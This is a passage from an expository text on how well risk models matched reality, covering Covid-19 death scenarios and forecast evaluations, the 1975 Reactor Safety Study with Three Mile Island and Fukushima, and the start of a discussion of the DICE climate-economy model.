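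They estimated that if nobody did anything, 81% of the population would catch the virus and about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die. A detailed simulation was hardly needed to get this death toll. In the three-group model above, 88% of people catch the virus, and if 0.9% of them die, a population of 65 million has about 515,000 deaths. The match is partly luck, since the two models disagree about how many people catch the virus. The simulation was more useful for comparing combinations of measures, whose effects are hard to judge by intuition.

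Ferguson and colleagues modelled policies that would slow the epidemic for about three months without stopping it. If people with symptoms isolated at home, their households went into quarantine and people over 70 avoided contact with others, deaths would fall by about half. If schools and universities also closed, peak demand for intensive-care beds would fall by 69–81% instead of 67%, but deaths would fall by only about 30%. The team notes that, in general, stricter measures of this kind leave more people susceptible when they end, so a second wave can follow. This probably explains the result. An official who ranked the measures one at a time would have missed it, and the better policy also depends on whether the official wants to reduce peak demand for beds or total deaths.

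Even the best of these temporary policies would have led to about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and required at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as were available. The team therefore recommended suppression, reducing contacts until each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The strictest measures would be switched on and off until a vaccine arrived. The next table gives the team's estimates of deaths in Great Britain over two years if social distancing, and school closure where the policy includes it, begin whenever 100 new cases enter intensive care in a week.

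| R₀ | No measures | Isolation, quarantine and distancing | Isolation, distancing and closed schools | All four measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 9,900 | 8,300 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 87,000 | 19,000 | 13,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 26,000 | 16,000 |

The totals vary a great deal with R₀, but the order of the policies stays the same. That helps a government that has to choose before it knows R₀. The order could still be wrong, because every row shares some assumptions. For example, the team assumed that children spread the virus as much as adults do. If they spread it less, closing schools would help less, and the table doesn't cover that case. The team also left out the economic and ethical costs of each policy, which ministers had to weigh for themselves.

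### A scenario mistaken for a forecast

The figure of 510,000 deaths came from a scenario, which describes what would happen under stated conditions, rather than from a forecast of what will happen. Ferguson and colleagues called those conditions unlikely because they expected people to change their behaviour even without government orders.

Nine days later, with Britain in lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. The Daily Wire, an American news site, presented this in its headline as a drastic revision of his model. Ferguson replied, in a statement quoted by Truth or Fiction (2020), that "our lethality estimates remain unchanged" and that the lower number reflected the new restrictions. National Review traced the lower figures to the on-and-off lockdowns in the original report, and the table above does contain several totals below 20,000.

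Ferguson was right about what the report had said. But to turn its scenarios into a forecast, someone has to decide which R₀ and which policy best match the real world, as the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) pointed out at the time. Ferguson made that choice when he gave the committee his figure. Although critics had accused him of exaggerating, his forecast was less than half the actual number of deaths. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, later gave numbers that imply about 48,000 deaths in England alone by 1 July 2020 (Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*).

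Nobody can check the projection of 510,000 deaths in the same way, because it assumed that Britain would do nothing, and Britain did act. The Imperial team released the files needed to reproduce the report's tables, and CODECHECK, a scheme in which someone else runs the code behind a publication, issued a certificate for them. The certificate shows that the program produces the published numbers, but it does not validate the model.

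### The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub

Short-term forecasts can be checked against what later happened, and researchers in the United States did this on a large scale. In April 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the Forecast Hub, to which any team could submit weekly forecasts. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the organisers combined the models' latest forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public statements.

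Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, tested 28 of these models, counting the ensemble, on weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks. Teams had to submit ranges as well as single numbers, so the researchers needed a score that rewards narrow ranges but punishes those that miss. For one range it works like this:

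score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Here α is the chance the forecaster gives to an outcome outside the range, and a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% range of 80 to 120 deaths and a second gives 50 to 160. If 100 people die, the first scores 40 and the second 110, so the more confident forecaster does better. If 150 people die, the first range misses by 30 and scores 40 + 4 × 30 = 160, while the second still scores 110. The full measure, called the weighted interval score, combines several such ranges with the error of the median estimate.

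Cramer and colleagues compared each model with a baseline that used the latest week's death count as its forecast. Nine of the other 27 models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble did best, with 39% less error than the baseline, though the best single model came close with 37%. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, but three models' 95% ranges contained it less than half the time.

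The ensemble was the most accurate overall because it was rarely far off, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model. Combining forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low. If three models predict 80, 100 and 150 deaths and 110 people die, the models are off by 30, 10 and 40, but their average is exactly right. A user who picked one model would have to know in advance which would do well, and Cramer and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed constantly from place to place and week to week.

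Ensembles do not always have this advantage over single models. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered 13 teams over ten weeks and found that the ensemble did well but did not clearly beat the single models.

Adding other kinds of data did not reliably improve forecasts either. Of the seven best single models in the American study, three used nothing beyond counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, while four also used other data, such as records of people's movements. Machine learning gave mixed results. GT-DeepCOVID, which used a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), had 25% less error than the baseline. UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM, which added a neural network to a conventional simulation, had 17% less. UMass-MechBayes, which used equations like those above, had 37% less. These forecasts end in October 2021, so they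 are a poor guide to what machine learning can do now.

Error grew quickly as models forecast further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state had roughly three to four times as much. But the models did better against the baseline at four weeks, when an average of 19 beat it, than at one week, when only 11 did. This is presumably because last week's deaths are a good guide to next week's but not to next month's.

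### Forecasts that change behaviour

The models did worst when the epidemic changed direction. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Averaging the forecasts did not help, because nearly all the models were wrong in the same direction.

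One reason is that β depends not only on the virus but also on how many people meet and how closely, which changes when governments close restaurants or when people read about full hospitals. Only seven of the 28 models contained an explicit assumption that such behaviour would change during the forecast period. The Hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change, but in practice most teams assumed a particular course of policy and behaviour.

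The forecasts may have contributed to their own errors. In the city of one million, a modeller who expects nothing to change will forecast 18,000 infections on day 40. If the forecast frightens people into cutting their contacts by a third, the number on that day will be about 1,000. The forecast will look 18 times too high even though the modeller made no mistake about the virus. To get the number right, the modeller would also have to predict how people would react to the forecast, which hurricane modellers don't have to do.

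It is hard to know how much this happened. Cramer and colleagues mentioned the feedback as a possibility but did not measure it. Lammers and colleagues showed that people support distancing more when they better understand the epidemic's growth, which makes the effect plausible, although people who say they support distancing may not stay at home. Governments certainly reacted to models, since the Imperial team wrote that its results had informed policy in Britain and elsewhere.

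Forecasts at turning points are also difficult to test fairly. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the weeks when the trend changed will favour models that always predict dramatic changes. Such a model would score well in those weeks even though it would be wrong in most others.

### People against models in Germany and Poland

If the models missed changes in behaviour, people who followed the news might do better. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) tested this over 21 weeks from October 2020. They asked volunteers to forecast cases and deaths by adjusting a curve on a website, and averaged the answers into a crowd forecast. They compared it with an ensemble of other teams' models (about five on average) and with two models of their own. One, the renewal model, estimated how many people each case was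 infecting and assumed this number would stay the same. The other, the convolution model, calculated deaths from earlier cases, allowing for the delay between them.

The table shows the errors of forecasts made two weeks ahead, using the same score as the American study. The ensemble's error is set to 1, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
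| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The crowd had 11% less error than the ensemble for cases but 26% more for deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are fairly good at predicting trends that are hard to model. When cases in Germany stopped rising in November 2020, every method missed the change, but the crowd adjusted fastest. Its members may have known that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its rules for testing on 11 November, which would reduce the number of cases reported. The renewal model could not account for either change and kept projecting the earlier growth.

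Forecasting deaths is a different problem, because most people who will die in the next two weeks are already ill. Forecasters must estimate what share of recent cases will end in death and how long that takes. A computer does this consistently, while the crowd tended to guess too high. The renewal model's poor result on deaths fits this explanation, since it did not use case numbers.

People were also far too confident. The crowd's 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The models were overconfident about cases too, but less so.

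Only 32 people took part, a typical forecast combined six people's answers, and most participants stopped after one attempt. The only two who submitted forecasts every week were authors of the study. Most participants lived in Britain, so they may have known less about events in Germany and Poland than local people would. The result supports the idea that people can improve a model's forecast of cases, but these limits make it weak evidence of how much.

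The same researchers' figures suggest that combining the two is worthwhile. Adding the crowd forecast and the renewal model to the ensemble reduced its error in predicting cases two weeks ahead by about 10%. On its own, the convolution model predicted deaths less accurately than the ensemble, but adding it would have improved the ensemble. A weaker forecast can help if its errors differ from those of the others.

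*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up study conducted in the summer of 2021, found that the crowd did about as well as a European ensemble on both cases and deaths, though the result depended on details of the scoring. Some participants forecast only the number of people each case would infect, and a computer used their forecasts to calculate cases and deaths. This method did about as well as direct forecasting for cases and worse for deaths.

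### Britain's preparations for influenza

All of these forecasts began after the virus had arrived, too late to make up for mistakes in the earlier ranking of which diseases to prepare for. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The British government kept a national risk assessment, a classified list that gave each danger a likelihood and a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* sets out the 2019 edition's two scenarios for infectious disease, an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of any other new disease that would make 2,000 people ill and kill 200.

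The figure of 200 came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a related coronavirus. In 2013, an expert committee had advised that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. The table required a number and left out this warning. The Inquiry calls it a significant error to have based the scenario on SARS alone, because this suggested to planners that a disease other than influenza would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

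While the estimated death toll for a new SARS-like disease stayed at 200, no increase in its estimated likelihood could have moved it up the list. Officials told the health secretary in 2018 that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of happening each year and could kill 750,000 people, an expected loss of 22,500 deaths a year. Even if they had expected a new SARS-like disease every year, 200 deaths would still have been less than 1% of that.

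The Inquiry accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, but criticises officials for assuming that all pandemics would resemble it. They planned to treat large numbers of sick people and gave little thought to stopping the spread, so Britain lacked the means to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. They also assessed emergencies mostly one at a time, even though the response to a pandemic can cause a second emergency. The lockdown accounted for part of a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020.

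Several people had noticed these problems. A review of the 2009 influenza pandemic recorded concern that officials might mistake worst-case scenarios for predictions, a confusion that later surrounded Report 9. In 2013 and twice in 2014, Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, urged more attention to prevention. He told the Inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". In July 2019, six months before the virus reached Britain, his successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote that the method did not capture how one risk can amplify another. The official in charge of the assessment agreed that this was worth exploring.

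The Inquiry wants officials to plan for several scenarios for each risk and to give less weight to likelihood, which is often impossible to estimate well. The first proposal would have helped, because a scenario with a fast-spreading coronavirus would have exposed the lack of testing. The official in charge objected that her staff lacked the capacity for it. That is a real constraint, although a program can run extra scenarios with little extra effort once people have specified them. The second proposal is harder to apply, because people can imagine endless unlikely disasters, and officials who ignore likelihood will need another way to choose among them. The government's 2022 assessment includes more general pandemic scenarios.

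### The argument over an earlier lockdown

In November 2025 the Inquiry used a model's result to judge the government's decisions. Hallett said the evidence suggested that a lockdown one week earlier than 23 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure came from Ferguson's team at Imperial. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, a GB News article, that two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected in February 2026 that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact.

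The size of the effect is plausible. In the simple model above, infections multiply by 2.5 in a week, so a lockdown that began a week earlier would start with 60% fewer people infected. But this holds only if nobody reduced their contacts during that week, and the government had already announced restrictions short of a lockdown on 16 March. The more people had changed their behaviour before the 23rd, the fewer deaths an earlier order would have prevented. Hallett's wording, "the evidence suggests", allows for this uncertainty, but she gives a single figure without a range, so readers cannot tell how large the uncertainty is.

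## The Reactor Safety Study and the accidents that followed

Engineers who estimate how often a nuclear reactor's core will melt have only three large accidents to check their estimates against, far fewer outcomes than epidemic forecasters have. They know much more about a reactor's individual parts, because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough that engineers can count the failures. In the 1970s the United States used these counts to estimate the risk from a whole reactor.

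The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. Wellock, in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls the task "mind-boggling", since a reactor had thousands of safety components. Rasmussen proposed to combine more powerful computers, fault trees and a growing record of operating data. About 60 people worked for three years on the study, which cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the older commission in 1975, published the result that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400. The team analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent the 100 reactors it expected the country to have by about 1980.

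### From a power cut to a melted core

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive material in it is still decaying. If nothing removes this heat, the cooling water boils away and the fuel melts. Rasmussen's team used event trees to find the ways this could happen. An event tree starts with one disturbance and splits in two at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. A broken pipe followed by four safeguards gives 2⁴ = 16 paths. The engineers could cross out about half of these because one safeguard was electric power, and the other three could not work without it.

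One of the more important paths at Surry starts when the plant loses power from the grid. The reactor shuts down and its normal cooling stops, so backup pumps have to supply water. The table multiplies the yearly frequency of the power cut by the chance of each later failure.

| Step | Chance | Frequency per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | once in 5 years | 0.2 |
| The backup water supply fails | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
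| Nobody restores grid power within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
| Power also returns too late for the systems that protect the containment building | about 0.5 | 0.000003 |
| Pressure bursts the containment | about 0.6 | 0.000002 |

The core therefore melts in this way about once in 170,000 years of operation. In roughly a third of those cases, the containment bursts and releases a large amount of radioactive material.

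The figure in the second row depends on the first. The backup water supply would fail about once in 25,000 attempts with the grid working, but about once in 6,700 with the grid down, because some of its pumps were electric and Surry's two reactors shared a diesel generator that could serve only one of them at a time. An analyst who missed this interaction would have estimated the accident to be almost four times rarer than the team did.

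Nobody had watched the backup supply long enough to measure a chance of 1 in 6,700. The team calculated most such figures with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The study's example is the power for a plant's safety equipment, which fails if the plant loses either the alternating current that drives the equipment or the direct current that controls it. Engineers draw this as an OR gate and add the two chances, which is accurate enough when both are small, so 0.001 and 0.001 give 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's own generators both fail. Engineers draw this as an AND gate and multiply the chances if the two failures are independent. For example, if the grid were down 1 time in 50 and the generators failed to start 1 time in 20, both would fail 1 time in 1,000.

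The engineers continued down each tree until they reached parts with a record of failures. These records often came from oil and coal plants or chemical works, because reactors had not run for long enough to provide their own. Many of the failure rates were uncertain, and the top of the range could be 10 or 100 times the bottom. The team therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each rate from a lognormal range like those of risks A and B in the opening example. To estimate the harm, it combined possible releases with weather and population in 140,000 ways, and no committee could have done either calculation by hand.

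### Small leaks and routine shutdowns

Regulators had concentrated on one dramatic accident, the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and required emergency cooling systems to deal with it. The team's figures for Surry ranked other accidents higher.

| How the accident starts | How often it starts | Core melts per million years of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Break more than 6 inches wide | once in 10,000 years | 3 |
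| Break of 2 to 6 inches | once in 3,300 years | 6 |
| Break of half an inch to 2 inches | once in 1,000 years | 20 |
| The grid fails | once in 5 years | 6 |
| Two valves fail and expose a weak pipe to full pressure | once in 250,000 years | 4 |
| The reactor vessel ruptures | once in 10 million years | 0.1 |

The smallest breaks caused about seven times as many core melts as the largest, because they were ten times as common and the pumps meant for them were not much more reliable than those meant for large breaks. The risk also depended on operators, who had to reset the cooling system by hand after a break once the first supply of emergency water had run out. At Peach Bottom, which had a different type of reactor, pipe breaks added little to the risk. Most of it came from ordinary shutdowns, which happened about ten times a year, each with a tiny chance that the plant would fail to remove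 the heat.

The two valves in the fifth row separated water at 2,250 pounds per square inch from a cooling system built for 600. If both failed, the pipe would burst outside the containment building, and radioactive material could escape directly into the open air. This accident ranked fairly low among core melts but first among large releases. The first valve could also stick open without anyone knowing, leaving only the second to hold back the water. The team calculated that a cheap remedy, testing both valves every month, would make the accident about 20 times rarer. It is hard to see how anyone would have picked out these two valves among thousands of parts without a systematic search of this kind.

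The team added up all the paths and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, or one every 200 years for 100 reactors.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is also where such a model can go most badly wrong. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But the same worker may have fitted the wrong seal in both, or both may stand in a room that floods. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards that the model treats as independent.

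If 10% of each pump's failures have a shared cause, the chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The double failure is now 100 times as likely, although each pump is exactly as reliable as before. The next table changes the shared part and adds a third pump, assuming that a shared cause always disables every pump.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two pumps fail | All of three pumps fail |
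|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

A third pump makes total failure 1,000 times rarer if the pumps share no causes of failure, but it makes almost no difference if 10% of failures have a shared cause. In that case, the plant would do better to put the second pump in another room or buy it from another maker. The percentage of failures with a shared cause matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, yet engineers usually have the least data on it.

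Rasmussen's team knew this and called shared failures the most uncertain area of its work. It traced many of them through the trees, as with the shared generator at Surry. Where it could not, it sometimes had to guess. For an earthquake as large as a plant was designed to withstand, the team put the chance of damage to one safety system at 1 in 1,000. The chance of two systems both failing would then be 1 in a million if they were independent and 1 in 1,000 if they always failed together. The team took the geometric midpoint, about 1 in 32,000, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 in either direction.

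In March 1975, a few months before the final report came out, a shared failure occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the sealant around electrical cables, and the fire disabled many of one reactor's emergency cooling systems at once. Operators improvised with other pumps to keep the core covered with water. The study team had judged that fires were unlikely to cause a large release of radioactivity. Based on this one fire, it estimated that fires might add about 20% to the frequency of core melts, and it concluded that its judgement still held.

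### What reviewers rejected and what they kept

The study's *Executive Summary* put the yearly chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million, about the same as for a meteorite. Its comparison with other dangers counted only deaths soon after the accident. By the summary's figures, an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at a given reactor would kill fewer than ten people at first, but would cause about 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Over 30 years that is roughly 5,000 deaths. If the comparison had included them, reactors would still have ranked well below many other dangers, but by a much smaller margin.

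After Congressman Morris Udall raised doubts about the summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the summary a poor description of the study's contents and found the study's main report too hard to follow for outsiders to check it properly.

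Rasmussen's team had said that its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. Lewis and his colleagues complained mainly that this range was far too narrow, because the data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong and nobody could measure common-cause failures well. They doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team believed. But they also found errors that overstated the risk, since the team had given operators no credit for the kind of improvising they had done at Browns Ferry. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to believe that the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty.

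The nuclear industry's researchers disagreed about the direction of the study's error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier work by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study was probably too pessimistic and that, if its results were too optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than four. Electricity companies fund the institute, and such a firm limit is hard to accept when the dispute is partly about accidents that nobody has thought of.

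The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, although one of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever give high confidence in a core-melt frequency far below what experience had shown. The reviewers gave the pair of valves as an example of the method's value, since the plants concerned had already dealt with the problem. They also complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had changed their priorities enough to match the rest of the ranking, which had drawn attention to small leaks, routine disturbances and human error.

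The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In 1975 the NRC had called the same study "a soundly based and impressive work". NRC staff could still use the study's method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but could calculate the absolute chance that a system would fail only if they had adequate data. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would also get the review.

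### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the main water pumps for the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as it should. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water for eight minutes. Meanwhile, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

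The accident began with a routine disturbance, became a small leak and turned serious through human error. The reviewers had accused the NRC of neglecting all three dangers. One accident cannot confirm a whole ranking, but this one supports the claim that regulators had worried too much about breaks in large pipes. It does not show that the model had redirected their attention, since the ranking had been in print for more than three years and the NRC acted on it only after the accident.

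The trees also did not fully match the accident. Rasmussen's team had accounted for operators forgetting a step or leaving a valve in the wrong position. It is much harder to account for operators turning down a working safeguard because they misunderstand what is happening, since there are so many ways to misunderstand a reactor. The team had also assumed that a core would melt completely or not at all.

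An earlier incident had given a more specific warning than the model. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned his colleagues in early 1978, but no new instructions reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

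The NRC later had analysts search for such near misses systematically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes their 1982 report on events at American plants from 1969 to 1979. The analysts screened 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and judged 52 events to be significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second, so the list supports Rasmussen's team on small leaks and the reviewers on fires. Near misses give analysts far more outcomes to learn from than meltdowns do, but someone still has to estimate how close each one came to a meltdown. The analysts' figures implied that the 1975 study had set the risk too low, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, thought those figures were about 30 times too high.

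### Later studies and what they left out

More plants then commissioned their own studies, called probabilistic risk assessments. Congress's auditor, the GAO (1983), examined one for the Indian Point plants near New York. Many analysts considered it the best yet, but the GAO found that, like all the others, it gave uncertain results that nobody could compare with those for other plants. A ranking of plants by their published risks would have partly reflected differences in analysts' assumptions.

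The NRC's successor to the 1975 study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and relied heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists. In 1989 the NRC set up a committee of American and foreign experts to review it. Lewis had found this kind of check inadequate in the first study. At Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants where the new team analysed fires and earthquakes, it found that these could add as much risk as failures inside the plant, or more. The first team had expected earthquakes to contribute almost nothing.

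Other gaps are harder to close. Rasmussen's team admitted it could not prove that it had found every important path to an accident, and it left out sabotage because it had no convincing way to estimate the probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter reactor safety, argues that later studies also neglected ageing equipment and vessel failure and underestimated how often workers make mistakes. Some support for this came in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid from a slow leak had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

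### Fukushima

The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 failed in a sequence that Rasmussen's team would have recognised. The plant lost grid power, its generators failed, and nobody restored cooling in time. Analysts had underrated the risk that a single cause could bring about all three failures.

Engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s for a tsunami about 3 metres high, based on waves from the 1960 Chile earthquake at a nearby port. Tepco, the plant's owner, later raised the figure to about 6 metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power, much of it in basements. Only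 one of the plant's 13 emergency generators could still supply power.

The historical record went back much further than 1960. In 869 a tsunami carried sand several kilometres inland on the plains north of the plant. Geologists who dug up such sand layers estimated that waves of this kind struck roughly once in 1,000 years, and in 2009 a geologist raised the 869 tsunami at a meeting on the plant's safety. Japanese government seismologists had warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008 Tepco's engineers used this warning to calculate a possible wave of 15.7 metres at the site. The company's managers doubted the assumption behind the calculation and asked for further study instead of building defences.

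A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. In the table for Surry, the three failures that lead to a melted core have a combined frequency of 6 in a million years. If a great tsunami strikes once in 1,000 years and makes all three failures nearly certain, the frequency rises to about 1,000 in a million years, which would make this one path about 20 times as likely as all the paths in Rasmussen's study combined. Not every such tsunami would reach 14 metres at the site, but even if only one in ten did, that would be enough to double the total.

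The 1975 NRC study considered tidal waves and judged their contribution small, because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. This reasoning is sound only if designers estimate those waves correctly. Japanese companies' risk studies before 2011 mostly covered failures inside the plant, so nobody could have learned from their totals that designers had underestimated the waves.

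Analysts had also usually studied one reactor at a time. At Fukushima, an explosion in the building of reactor 1 damaged a power cable that workers had just laid to reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 blew up the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core at the time. A model of a single reactor either leaves out the neighbouring reactors or counts help from them as a safeguard.

### The accident record and the case for ranking

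The 1975 estimate of one core melt per 20,000 years of operation can be compared with the record, but only crudely. The table counts accidents at commercial power plants in which a large part of a core melted, and the years of operation are approximate.

| Record | Years of operation | Accidents expected | Accidents that happened | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |
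| United States to 2025 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World to March 2011 | 14,500 | 0.7 | 3 | 4% |

The first and third rows make the study look worse than it was, because they stop just after an accident. The third also includes the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the team had not studied. Without Chernobyl, the chance of two or more accidents at the study's estimated rate is about 15%. But the row counts Fukushima as one accident although three reactors melted, and a model that treats reactors separately would hardly ever produce three meltdowns at once. The American record fits the estimate, but it would also fit a rate several times higher. The world's record suggests that 1 in 20,000 was too low for the average plant.

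Defenders reply that these models are mainly for ranking weaknesses and that the total matters less. Lewis and his colleagues took much the same view, as did the NRC in 1979. A good reason for this view is that shared errors partly cancel in a comparison, as with risks A and B. If engineers assume that diesel generators are three times as reliable as they are, every path that needs one generator to fail will look three times too rare, but the order of those paths will stay the same.

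This defence works for the valves at Surry but not for the sea wall at Fukushima, because the ranking omits any accident path that analysts leave out of the model. An engineer at Fukushima who relied on a model that covered only failures inside the plant would have spent the safety budget on better pumps and put the sea wall last. Some decisions also require an estimate of the total risk. Nobody can tell whether reactors are more dangerous than dams, or whether a site near a city is acceptable, by knowing only which valve is the weakest. An analyst can allow for the chance that the whole calculation is wrong, with a formula that people who compare global catastrophes now use, but this does not reveal which path is missing.

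### How American regulators use the models now

The NRC says it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Its inspectors have used the models to grade violations from green to red, according to how much each raises the estimated frequency of core damage. An increase of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year is green, and an increase of more than 1 in 10,000 per year is red. This is close to the use Lewis recommended, because inspectors compare the same plant with and without the fault.

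New reactors are a harder case. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says the NRC began to explore more risk-based rules in the mid-2000s, but the existing rules remained prescriptive and written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Congress eventually told the NRC to write a new rule. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* reports that the NRC announced the final version, Part 53, on 25 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that companies can still use the two older routes, Parts 50 and 52, instead.

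The law firm K&L Gates writes in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) that risk assessment mostly supplements other evidence under the older rules but is central under Part 53. The Breakthrough Institute, a policy group, notes in *Part 53* that an applicant under the new rule may use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or both, as long as it can show what might go wrong and how the design would protect the public.

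The new route is meant mainly for designs that differ from today's water-cooled reactors. Some may need fewer pumps and valves, which would make their trees simpler. But Lewis and his colleagues approved of absolute estimates only where engineers had adequate data, and a design nobody has operated has no record of failures or near misses. The NRC will therefore depend most on these models for the reactors with the least outcome feedback, and its engineers will have to judge whether an applicant has left out a hazard like the tsunami.

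## Models of the economic damage from climate change

Nobody can observe how rich the world would have been without global warming, so economists who estimate its economic damage have even fewer outcomes to check their estimates against than reactor engineers do. Governments use these estimates to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, and central banks use them to judge how much warming threatens the banks they supervise.

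The best-known model is DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. The figures below for its 2023 version come from a working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. The journal version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), has the same title but treats risk differently, so some of its results may differ.

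### From output to warming and back

The program calculates the future in five-year steps, each starting with the world's output of goods and services. In 2020 every $1,000 of output released about 290 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and Barrage and Nordhaus assume that this amount falls by 1.5% a year at first. So if output grows by 3% a year, emissions still grow by about 1.5% a year.

Oceans and land absorb some of the carbon dioxide, but a smaller share as total emissions grow. The rest stays in the air and traps heat. If the concentration doubles from its pre-industrial level, the planet eventually warms by 3°C, although the deep ocean delays part of this warming for centuries. Warming destroys a share of economic output. People spend some of what is left on cutting emissions, consume most of the remainder and invest the rest in machines and buildings, which help produce output in the next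 time step.

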